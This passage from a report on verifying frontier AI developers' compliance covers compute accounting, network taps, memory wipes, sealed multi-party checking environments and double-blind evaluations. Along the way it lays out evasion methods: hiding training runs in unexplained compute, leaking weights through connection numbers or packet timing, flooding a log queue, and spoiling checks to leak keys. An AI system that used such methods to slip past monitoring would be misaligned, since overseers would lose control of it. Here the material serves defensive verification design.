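| Recomputing inference | The record of questions, answers and settings; whoever holds the copied weights | A small sample can cover a large service | Published tests on models of up to 30 billion weights; a company prototype in production |
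| Recomputing training | The record of data and checkpoints | From 1.3% of the run for memorization tests to 26% or more for strong random checks | Published tests on models of up to 1 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The cryptography and the conversion to whole numbers | Minutes per pass for models with 7 to 13 billion weights | Research systems |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and the record of data | About 15 minutes per step for a small image network | Early research |

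For an ordinary audit, recomputing inference is the most practical of these methods, since the developer already lets the auditors examine its models. The cost is modest, and the developer benefits from finding its own faults. Rival governments have more reason to wait for faster zero-knowledge proofs, which would not require either side to hand over weights or trust the other's chips. Until then, they could recompute samples at a site that both control.

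Neither approach covers answers that the developer does not record. A favored customer who asked for a forbidden model would have no reason to report that the answers came without proofs.

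## Finding what the company's records leave out

Most of the checks described so far start with something the developer has disclosed, such as a listed chip, a log entry or an answer to a customer. An AAL-4 audit also needs completeness, meaning that the auditors have seen everything that matters. Otherwise, a developer could pass every check on its declared work and still break its promises through work it never declared.

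Completeness is the hardest requirement because the auditors have to show that something did not happen. One good record can prove that a training run took place, but to rule out any other run, the auditors have to know about every chip and explain what each one was doing. Some of the worst violations also leave very little trace. An engineer can disable a safeguard by changing one line in a settings file, which uses no extra computing power. A portable drive that writes 500 megabytes per second can copy the two-terabyte model in a little over an hour.

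### Accounting for a month of computing

In compute accounting, auditors work out how much computing the developer's chips could have done and subtract the declared work they have verified. They then ask whether the remainder is large enough to hide a violation.

The invented developer's 100,000 accelerators can do about 10²⁶ operations in a 30-day month. A secret fine-tuning run might take 10²² operations, which is smaller than the forbidden job in the earlier examples. One accelerator does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run would need about 290 chip-days, or 0.01 percent of the month's capacity. All three sites working together would finish it in about four minutes.

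A harmful change might need much less computation. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight for each token of text, so 10²² operations could train all trillion weights on about 1.7 billion tokens. A run on a hundredth of that text would take only three chip-days.

The table shows how much the developer could hide each month, depending on how much of its computing the auditors can't explain.

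| Unexplained share of computing | Operations that could be hidden each month | Time to pass the 10²⁵ declaration threshold | Secret runs of 10²² operations that fit in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 58 days | About 520 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 289 days | About 100 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10²³ | 8 years | About 10 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 × 10²² | 79 years | 1 |

If the auditors can explain 99 percent of the computing, a hidden run above the threshold would take most of a year on the remaining 1 percent, and one ten times larger would take about eight years. Accounting can therefore put a useful limit on large hidden training runs. To rule out one small fine-tuning run, the auditors would have to explain more than 99.99 percent. *Frontier AI Auditing* says AAL-4 should catch "even relatively small hidden training runs and inference jobs", but compute accounting alone can't support the paper's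 sample finding that a company has kept to restrictions on fine-tuning.

### Why the totals are uncertain

Even reaching 99 percent would be difficult. The simplest method that Baker and colleagues propose is to compare the hours the chips were active with an estimate of the hours the declared work should have taken. The estimate depends on utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful operations. Utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

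Suppose the developer's accelerators have a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the auditors believe that 40 percent is the highest achievable utilization. If the developer's engineers secretly reach 44 percent, they can finish a full month of declared work in 65.5 million of the 72 million available chip-hours. The chips could do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in the remaining 6.5 million chip-hours, just enough to pass the declaration threshold.

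If the auditors assumed 50 percent efficiency to be safe, an honest developer running at 40 percent would be unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors could give honest developers technical help to reach that efficiency.

Auditors can also estimate how many operations the chips performed by multiplying the energy they used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The number per unit of energy changes with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data the chip moves, and the chip's speed and temperature. Training programs also often repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the training requires. Baker and colleagues report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. This ordinary variation is at least 100 times the share of computing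 that the secret fine-tuning run would need.

A few meters can measure the electricity going into a whole data center, but the readings include power used by cooling and network equipment. Measuring each chip separately might require changes to the server design. If each accelerator draws one kilowatt, the fine-tuning run uses about 7 megawatt-hours out of a monthly total of 72,000. A meter that is accurate to half a percent could be wrong by 360 megawatt-hours.

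The auditors can also look at the pattern of power use over time, which may differ between training and inference even if the totals are the same. At the May 2026 workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed initial work on such power signatures, but *AViD Workshop 2026* gives no accuracy figures. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI system used readings of power, memory, temperature and chip activity to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of the model.

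Work is much harder to classify when someone is trying to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone would probably not be enough against a state, though temporary access to the code would help because auditors could collect correctly labeled examples. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might finish a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the expected pattern, then use the saved hours for something else.

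### Capturing what crosses the cables

A secret job is much less useful if nobody can get its results out of the data center. Cankaya's plan for rival governments therefore concentrates on the cables. Guards and inspectors first make sure that a group of accelerators can communicate with the outside only through cables that the auditors have tapped. For inference, the group could be as small as a few hundred chips. The plan would handle a customer's question as follows:

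1. An optical splitter copies the question as it enters and the answer as it leaves, along with all the other traffic on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. It has fixed circuits instead of software, and it can't tell a customer's question from a software update.
3. The hashes travel to the auditors over a fiber that also has a splitter. The developer sees the same hashes and recalculates them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
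4. The developer keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains.
5. The auditors later choose some of the hashes at random. The developer puts the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own data center.
6. Computers in that environment check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again and examine whether the use was allowed. If the sample passes, the auditors learn almost nothing else about it.

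The confidential data never leaves the data center, even in encrypted form. If the developer can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A recomputation that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the manifest may be false or some equipment may have failed.

This record is more complete than the developer's own logs because the tap captures everything on the cable. If the developer secretly gave a customer an answer from an unapproved model, it would have to list the answer as an approved model's work. Auditors who sampled it would find the false entry by recomputing the answer. They could catch a disabled filter in a similar way, since the approved system would refuse a request that the recorded one had answered. If someone sent the weights out over the network, the developer would have to account for two terabytes of outgoing data in the manifest.

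Storing the traffic is manageable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that services that send answers piece by piece add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token. If the invented developer gives 100 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, it has to store about 20 terabytes daily, enough to fill roughly one large hard drive.

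Other industries already capture traffic on this scale. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange, where EU financial rules require timestamped evidence. This shows that the basic equipment works, but an exchange doesn't have to assume that a hostile government is trying to fool its taps.

### Results that leave by another route

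A dishonest developer could hide data in parts of the traffic that recomputation doesn't check. For example, an ordinary internet connection begins with a 32-bit number that the sender's computer can choose. If the developer opened 100,000 connections per second and controlled these numbers, it could send out the two-terabyte model in about 58 days without changing any of the model's answers.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would overwrite such numbers. It would also alter the timing of packets, because timing can carry a message too. The replacement numbers have to be random, because an attacker who could predict them might hijack a connection. The developer and the auditors would generate them together, much as they would jointly draw the sample of chips for destructive testing. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small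 team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet built the hardwired version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need.

Data could also leave by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out the whole model would take about 500 years. But developers can sometimes store the result of fine-tuning as a small file of changes to the original model, and a 100-megabyte file would take about nine days to send.

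Taps at the edge of the data center make it difficult to use the results of secret computing outside, but they don't stop the computing, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. Taps between the accelerators could observe the work itself, but they would have to handle far more data, and Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

Training across several sites is also a problem, because the sites exchange enormous amounts of data. The invented developer would face this problem if it used all 100,000 accelerators for one run. Cankaya suggests treating each site as a separate unit and sampling the links between them at random, so that the developer can't predict which ones the auditors will examine. A reader of the draft suggested also comparing the hashes of data leaving one site with those of data entering the next.

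Other readers were more worried about false alarms. Some of the checks in the sealed environment require judgment, such as deciding whether a conversation was part of an influence campaign, and Cankaya expects AI systems to make many of these decisions. If they wrongly flagged one sample in 1,000, a daily sample of 3,200 answers would produce about 1,200 false alarms a year. Someone cheating could keep violations rare enough to be mistaken for false alarms. Cankaya wants engineers to measure typical false alarms before anyone relies on the system, and both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate them. Neither step would help much if a real violation looked exactly like a common false alarm.

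The hardware engineering firm Amodo is now building parts of the design. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. Amodo hasn't yet reported results.

### Checking what is in memory

A secret job has to keep its model and data somewhere. In a memory challenge, the auditors' device asks a server for a randomly chosen piece of the data it is supposed to be holding and times the response. If the server has to fetch the piece from another machine, the answer should arrive later. Cankaya estimates that reading a server's own main memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes at least 1,000 to 2,000. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can reliably distinguish a local read from a remote one.

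The auditors can also have the developer wipe the memory by filling all of it with data the auditors specify. The auditors then ask for the contents of random locations. If the answers are correct and arrive quickly, the memory had no room for anything else. The developer then reloads only the approved software and models. A half-finished secret training run would be lost unless the developer had kept a copy elsewhere.

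Amodo has tested this method on a small scale, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports the results. Sending enough random data to fill the memory of a whole rack would take two to three hours over an ordinary data-center link, so the machine being wiped generates the data itself from a short starting value. A dishonest developer might then leave some of the memory free and recalculate the missing values when the auditors asked for them.

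To prevent this, each value depends on a long series of earlier ones. The engineers assumed an answer has to arrive within a thousandth of a second. The processor they tested could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so they used only values that take at least 65,536 hashes to recreate. The machine therefore has to calculate many values it never stores. One early version calculated about 2,000 times as many values as it stored and would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made the process much faster.

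The engineers first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, together with an attached drive. They then measured speeds on a server with H200 accelerators. They estimate from these measurements that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. The drive they tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. These figures correct an earlier post, which had left out part of the security requirement.

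If each of the invented developer's servers took 43 minutes to wipe, a weekly wipe would take up about 0.4 percent of the developer's computing time. Wiping the disks too would raise this to 14 percent, which few companies would accept. The auditors would also have to wipe all the connected machines at once, or the developer could move its secret data from one to another. Some memory also has to hold the wiping program. Amodo's engineers aim to keep this below one gigabyte, which is far too small for the developer's main model but could hold ten of the 100-megabyte files of fine-tuning changes.

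### Looking for chips at undeclared sites

None of these instruments helps if the secret work happens in a building the auditors don't know about. When a reader raised this objection, Cankaya agreed that it was a very important problem but left it out of the design, calling the solutions "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

The search can start with chip sales. If the manufacturer's records show 104,000 accelerators sold to the invented developer, but the developer can account for only 100,000 in use and 1,500 returned as faulty, 2,500 are missing. Those chips could pass the declaration threshold in 116 days. Tracking chips also works when a developer spreads one training run across many sites, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer it to searching for buildings.

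Sales records have gaps as well. Chips change hands, and many went on sale before anyone thought of tracking them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction. The Super Micro case suggests that these checks can't rely on serial numbers alone.

A large secret site is also hard to hide for other reasons. At the prices assumed earlier, 10,000 accelerators cost $300 million, which financial auditors might notice in the developer's accounts. The accelerators would draw about ten megawatts before cooling, so the site would need a substantial power connection or its own generators. Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared images can show waste heat. Suppliers of transformers, cooling equipment and other specialized parts know where they delivered their products.

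A determined government could put the site underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. But attempts to avoid one kind of detection often create more witnesses. Baker and colleagues consider, for example, an underwater data center, which satellites would probably miss. Only a few companies have experience building them, so the owner would have to trust one of those companies' staff to keep quiet.

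Small sites are harder to find. The secret fine-tuning run of 10²² operations would take 32 accelerators about nine days. The accelerators would fit in four servers costing about $1 million in total, which could barely hold the weights of the developer's main model. No satellite could pick out the building, and its electricity bill would be similar to that of many ordinary businesses.

Intelligence agencies can look for sites without the developer's cooperation, by recruiting sources or intercepting messages. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear verification, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. However, a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and other countries then have to decide whether to believe it. A purely private audit would have trouble reaching AAL-4, partly because it would lack access to this kind of intelligence.

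### Unannounced inspections

The inspections, interviews and bounties on the AAL-4 list can reveal things that nobody thought to measure.

An inspector might notice a cable that bypasses a network tap, a generator that the power meter doesn't cover, or a room that is missing from the floor plan. IAEA inspectors look for this kind of concealment at nuclear facilities by checking a plant's design, including during construction, for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers. In nuclear inspections, representatives of the inspected party accompany the inspectors continuously. This protects secrets, but it also lets the hosts see what the inspectors are interested in.

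Short notice gives the developer less time to stage what inspectors see. But an unannounced visit is much better at finding hidden equipment than hidden computing jobs, because equipment stays in place while a fine-tuning run may have ended the day before.

### Interviews and bounties

Staff can describe events that left no record. An engineer may remember that a manager asked for a filter to be turned off during a demonstration, or that a colleague was alone with a server and a portable drive. Interviewers can also ask two technicians separately about the same week and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues call interviews simple and well established but consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. They suggest limiting the questions to an agreed list so that interviewers can't collect trade secrets.

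Auditors have many people to ask about a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centers. A small fine-tuning job might need only two or three people.

A violation is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one reports it. If three know, the chance is about 6 percent, and it may be lower in practice because the managers would choose the three people they trusted most.

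Bounties are meant to raise these chances. The best evidence for bounties comes from American financial regulation. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers, who receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines their information helps produce. Baker and colleagues calculate that whistleblowers contributed to at least about $2 billion in fines. These awards show that people will report serious violations for money, but the figures don't measure how many violations went unreported.

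The SEC also operates in a country where whistleblowers have legal protection. Employees in an authoritarian state may risk more than their jobs, and the authorities may be monitoring all their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send many of its employees to meet the auditors in a building the auditors control. Because so many employees go, a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant.

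At those meetings, employees could also read the parts of the developer's declarations that concern their own work. If the developer had declared that Site C was used in March to answer customers' questions, a technician might remember that it was used to train a model. The technician wouldn't need to know that the training was forbidden or that anyone was hiding it.

A bounty for reporting stolen weights could help where the instruments are weakest, if someone besides the thief knows about the theft, such as a buyer or a friend who heard the thief boast.

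These methods may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work. If AI agents write the code, start the jobs and manage the servers, fewer employees will know what the company is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might have to train these agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A dishonest developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

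## Making the verification tools trustworthy to both sides

An AAL-4 audit would put network taps, logging software and the auditors' own computers inside the developer's data centers. The auditors have reason to worry that the developer, or a supplier working with it, has rigged these tools to hide cheating, and the developer has reason to worry that the tools will leak its weights, training data or customers' conversations.

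Cankaya plans for a worst case in which the developer wants to break the rules with its government's help and the inspecting government wants to steal the developer's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this conflict the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control. The information that would convince outsiders is often the information an organization most needs to protect. For example, to let auditors recompute one segment of its training run, the invented developer would have to hand over two 10-terabyte checkpoints and the text used between them, all of which a competitor would want.

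The simplest remedies rely on people. A developer can check the auditors' backgrounds, give them monitored laptops, make them work on site, and divide the most sensitive material so that no auditor sees all of it. Companies planning a merger similarly let a "clean team" read confidential files and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. These arrangements could work in a domestic audit, where an auditor who leaks may face a lawsuit or lose a license. They offer much less protection if the auditor's government ordered the leak.

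The auditors have secrets too. If the developer sees their safety tests in advance, it can train its model to pass them.

### What a formally verified tool would need

The AAL-4 list calls for "formally verified open-source cryptographic provenance tooling". This could be a program that hashes each checkpoint as it reaches storage, links it to the previous one and signs the record. Both sides could read the published source code, but they might miss a subtle fault, and they couldn't tell from the source what the data center was actually running. They would need five things:

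1. a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must and must not do
2. a machine-checked proof that the source code meets the specification
3. a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip, that both sides trust
4. a build process that anyone can repeat with the same result
5. evidence that the data center is running the published program

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test. A small program called a proof checker confirms each logical step, so neither side has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Both sides do have to trust the checker, but each could write its own.

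Many proofs apply only to the source code. A compromised compiler could add a hidden function that nobody reading the source would see. Engineers can avoid this by using a compiler that has itself been proven correct, or by proving that the compiled program matches the source.

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because the compiler may record details such as the date or a folder name. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a system whose builders removed such differences from every layer they could. Anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If the operator has substituted another version, one honest person can expose the swap by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

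Hardware attestation then lets the auditors check that the running program is the published one. In this system, the software creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in the chip's signed report. The auditors use that key for their encrypted connection, so they know they are connected to the program they checked, not another one on the same machine.

The chip's lowest layers of software remain closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept that users must trust AMD or Intel for these layers. They point out that the code is the same for every customer, so a data center's operator can't alter it to target one victim. This addresses the risk of a dishonest operator, but it would not satisfy a government that distrusts AMD or Intel.

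### What proofs cost

The best-known large proof is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). In 2009, its developers reported that verifying about 8,700 lines of code had taken about 20 person-years. About nine of those went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of the kernel itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years.

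Cryptographic code is usually shorter and easier to specify, because published standards already define the right answers. The developers of HACL*, a verified library that supplied code for the Firefox browser, reported in 2017 that simpler algorithms took about one person-week each. These included the hash function family that contains SHA-256. Algorithms that do arithmetic on very large numbers, such as those for digital signatures, took several person-months.

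It is therefore practical to verify a program for hashing and signing, but not everything on an ordinary server. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines of code. At that rate, an operating system with ten million lines would take about 13,000 person-years.

Cankaya therefore wants the parts that security depends on to be tiny. He cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's work before any results leave the machine. The prototype sentry has 3,543 lines of hardware description code, which would take about four and a half person-years to verify at the seL4 rate. This estimate is rough because engineers verify hardware and software with different methods.

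AI systems that write proofs could reduce these costs. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could help eliminate vulnerabilities in software and hardware, but it gives no figures for the savings. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists AI help with specifications and proofs among the research that governments and companies should fund, so it apparently doesn't treat such help as something auditors can rely on yet.

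Proofs are a good task for AI because the checker rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote it. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, the 11 person-years for the seL4 proof would shrink to about one. But people on both sides would still have to read the specification and agree that it covers everything they care about. They would need to take particular care if an AI system wrote it, because it is easier to prove that code meets a weak specification than a strong one.

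### When the specification leaves something out

A correct proof can still leave a way to cheat. Suppose the specification for the invented developer's logging program requires that whenever the program issues a receipt for a record, the record is in the log. Engineers prove that the code meets this requirement. The program also queues up to 10,000 incoming records. When the queue is full, the program discards new records without issuing receipts, which the specification doesn't forbid.

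A manager who wants to hide a fine-tuning job could flood the queue with harmless entries, such as temperature readings, and then start the job. The program would discard the record of the job, but every entry in the log would be valid and the proof would still be correct. The auditors could prevent this by requiring the program to accept every record or raise an alarm within ten seconds. The earlier rule that no server may start a job without a receipt would also prevent it.

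An omission from the specification can also hurt the developer. Suppose engineers have proved that a network tap sends only correct hashes, but the specification doesn't cover when it sends them. A hidden circuit could leak data by slightly delaying some of the hashes, with a delay standing for 1 and no delay for 0. At 1,000 hashes per second, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second.

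Something similar happened to WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. Researchers had proved security properties of the procedure that a device and a network use to agree on a key. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then showed that an attacker could trick a device into installing the same key again. This reset counters whose values must never repeat, which let the attacker decrypt some traffic. The proof was correct, but it hadn't covered how often a device may install a key.

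### Sealed environments that no single chip controls

Proofs are practical for small components, but auditors need large, fast computers to rerun a trillion-weight model. In Cankaya's plan, these computers sit in the sealed environment that checks samples of the tapped traffic. The environment could be as small as three racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than the whole building.

It would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditors and one by a third party. They would come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, because a flaw common to all three would defeat the comparison. A check on one of the model's answers would go as follows:

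1. The auditors send in the hash they want to check through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The developer supplies the matching data and the settings needed to rerun the model. Optical splitters give all three systems the same input.
3. Each system checks the data, reruns the model and reaches its own verdict.
4. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, they release only a minimal result, such as the hash of any data that broke the rules.
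5. The developer's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into light before passing it on. A splitter returns a copy to the auditors' system, which confirms that the message hasn't changed.

The sending end of the diode has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The developer can also watch the fiber to make sure nothing travels backward. Converting the outgoing signal removes messages hidden in the brightness or color of the light, and sending it at random times removes those hidden in its timing.

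With this arrangement, each side only has to trust its own computers. The developer can't fake a clean result because the auditors' system has to agree with it, and the auditors can't hide stolen weights in a verdict because the developer's system has to agree with every message that leaves. Either side can still block a result by making its own system disagree. A developer might do this whenever a check is about to expose a violation, so any disagreement has to trigger an investigation.

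The auditors could also leak information by deliberately making checks fail. Cankaya notes that each failure can reveal one bit, and he wants the two sides to agree on a limit. The choice of which check to spoil can reveal more. If the auditors' system runs 3,200 checks a day and spoils one, that choice can convey more than 11 bits, so 22 failures could leak a 256-bit key. The environment could reduce the leak to about one bit a day by releasing a single combined result for all the day's checks.

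The auditors may not have a trusted chip fast enough to rerun the model. Cankaya suggests that a small trusted computer could pass the question to an untrusted accelerator without revealing the answer the developer recorded. An altered accelerator then couldn't simply return the expected answer. But the developer also supplies the question and the settings, so the auditors would have to make sure it hadn't hidden the answer in them.

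The three systems must also produce identical results despite rounding differences between chips. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that got identical outputs from a language model on several types of Nvidia accelerator by fixing the order of the additions. A test on chips from different makers would be more convincing. He also cites SAFER PATH, a design that spreads a calculation across different processors in case some contain hardware Trojans. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it didn't test the benefit of different hardware.

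Some questions require judgment, such as whether a set of files shows a forbidden project. In *Agentic Witnessing*, another proposal Cankaya describes, an AI system reads the private files and may answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,000 questions could reveal at most 2,000 bits. This is far too little to copy a model but enough for seven encryption keys, so the developer would also need to approve the questions. The method also relies on a trusted execution environment, which Cankaya's own design avoids.

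Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya leaves open how to install it and supply it with power without creating new ways for data to leak. Building one environment in each data center would keep the evidence on site but create more places to guard. A single environment shared by several data centers would be easier to guard, but the developer would have to send confidential data out of its buildings.

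### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. They could measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a warhead, but a detailed measurement might reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier is a device that analyzes the measurement and shows inspectors only a simple result, such as a red or green light.

Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one operation on a compressed version of the radiation measurement. Their designers kept the calculations simple so that inspectors could understand the whole machine.

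Britain and Norway built a prototype information barrier and tried it in a mock dismantlement exercise in 2009, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. They showed that a country with nuclear weapons and one without could develop such a device jointly, but it remained difficult to show that nobody had altered a particular unit. Researchers at Princeton later built a barrier using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with only a few thousand transistors. They reasoned that nobody in the 1970s would have had a motive to sabotage the chip for a future warhead inspection.

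Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system", so his design compares the results of separate machines instead.

Making verification tools trustworthy to both sides should be easier for AI than for warheads in one respect. Digital evidence can be copied exactly, so three computers can start from the same data and compare every bit of their answers, whereas two radiation measurements of the same warhead always differ slightly. But a warhead information barrier has to do only a small calculation, while AI auditors may need to rerun a model with a trillion weights, which a processor as simple as the 6502 could not handle.

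### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tested a simpler arrangement on real accelerators. Its PySyft software helps two organizations agree on a calculation and run it in a secure enclave (another name for a trusted execution environment), so neither has to show its data to the other.

In 2024, OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used an Nvidia H100 accelerator and an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows from a biology data set called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's secret tests. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, less than a six-hundredth as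 many as the invented developer's main model.

Each side supplied a fake version of its data in the same format, so a researcher could write the test without seeing the real data. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and could check the enclave's attestation for themselves. The model and the questions traveled to the enclave over encrypted connections, and only the researcher who started the test received the results.

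The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should focus on the time people spend reaching agreement. Participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture, and neither side risked any real secrets.

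Two pilots in 2026 did involve real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in the local context.

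Google's code for running the model was confidential too. *Double Blind Evals* explains how a company can hide parts of its code from the other side. The software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A hidden section could multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but couldn't open a network connection.

The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break into an enclave. In these pilots, the cloud company also owned the model, and the TEE.fail attack suggests that someone with physical access to a server may not need the chip maker's help. Google had little reason to break into an enclave to read a safety test, but a government hiding a treaty violation might have a stronger one.

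The pilots also used machines with one H100 each, so they don't show that the method works for a model spread across 25 or more accelerators. An evaluator who can't see the weights needs another check, such as a comparison of hashes, to know that the company supplied the same model its customers use.

Other organizations have begun using the same software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop confidential evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST, the center's parent agency, expects the results to inform voluntary standards. EleutherAI and OpenMined also used PySyft to investigate a language model's private training data. This approach could help auditors look for forbidden material without receiving a copy of the data.

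### Attacking the verification system

Before two governments rely on any of these tools, skilled people should try to break them. The AAL-4 list already calls for such attacks. Cankaya suggests an especially direct one, in which a team tries to run undeclared work on monitored accelerators at a significant scale and get the results out.

The engineers who built a tool know it best, but if they are the ones to test it, they may miss flaws that come from their own assumptions. Government hackers have the most relevant skills, but a team that finds a reliable way to hide a training run might keep it secret so that its own country can use it. The two governments could also hire university groups and security firms from other countries, and pay them well for each flaw they report.

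Some teams should act as a dishonest auditor. The developer could put a random 256-bit number in a fake set of weights inside the sealed environment and challenge a team to recover it using only the permitted outputs. Recovering it would show that the environment leaks, even if nobody yet understands how.

The testers should report the detection rate for each hiding method separately, and the governments should judge the system by the lowest rate. Suppose a team makes 60 attempts to hide a job, ten with each of six methods, and the auditors catch 55. The overall detection rate is 92 percent, but if all five escapes used the same method, a real cheat would choose that method and escape about half the time.

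If the auditors caught all 60 attempts, and each had the same chance of escaping detection, they could say with 95 percent confidence that this chance was below 5 percent. But they would have learned nothing about whether they could catch a seventh method that the team hadn't thought of.

Tests should also include ordinary faults, such as a failed cable or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, so that both sides learn what an innocent failure looks like. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating a dispute over ambiguous technical evidence. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* similarly asks how a system could distinguish harmless optimizations from deliberate manipulation. For example, a developer that speeds up its software for commercial reasons may also change its power use and network traffic.

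The testers should publish the tool's design, the rules of the test, every method they tried and how often each one worked. They could withhold the instructions for a successful attack until the operators have fixed the flaw, as security researchers often do with ordinary software. Publishing the design would help a cheat prepare, but a hostile government could practice on a replica anyway. The auditors need to keep only their private keys and choice of samples secret.

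Fixing a flaw changes the program's hash and may invalidate the old proof, so both sides have to update the proof, rebuild the program and test it again before they install it. If the flaw is serious, they may have to choose between running the flawed version and running a corrected one that neither side has finished checking.

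## From evidence to a verdict on the company's risk profile

Once both sides accept the tools, the auditors will collect many separate results, such as matching hashes, chips that passed inspection, interview notes and a few unexplained alarms. They then have to explain how these results support a claim about the company, estimate how likely the audit was to miss a violation, and state which risks the evidence doesn't cover.

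### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start with a main claim, such as "this engine is safe to fly", and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test.

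They also have to explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a proposed safety case for frontier AI that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports it. A failed test attack, for example, supports that claim only if the testers were about as skilled as real attackers and had enough time.

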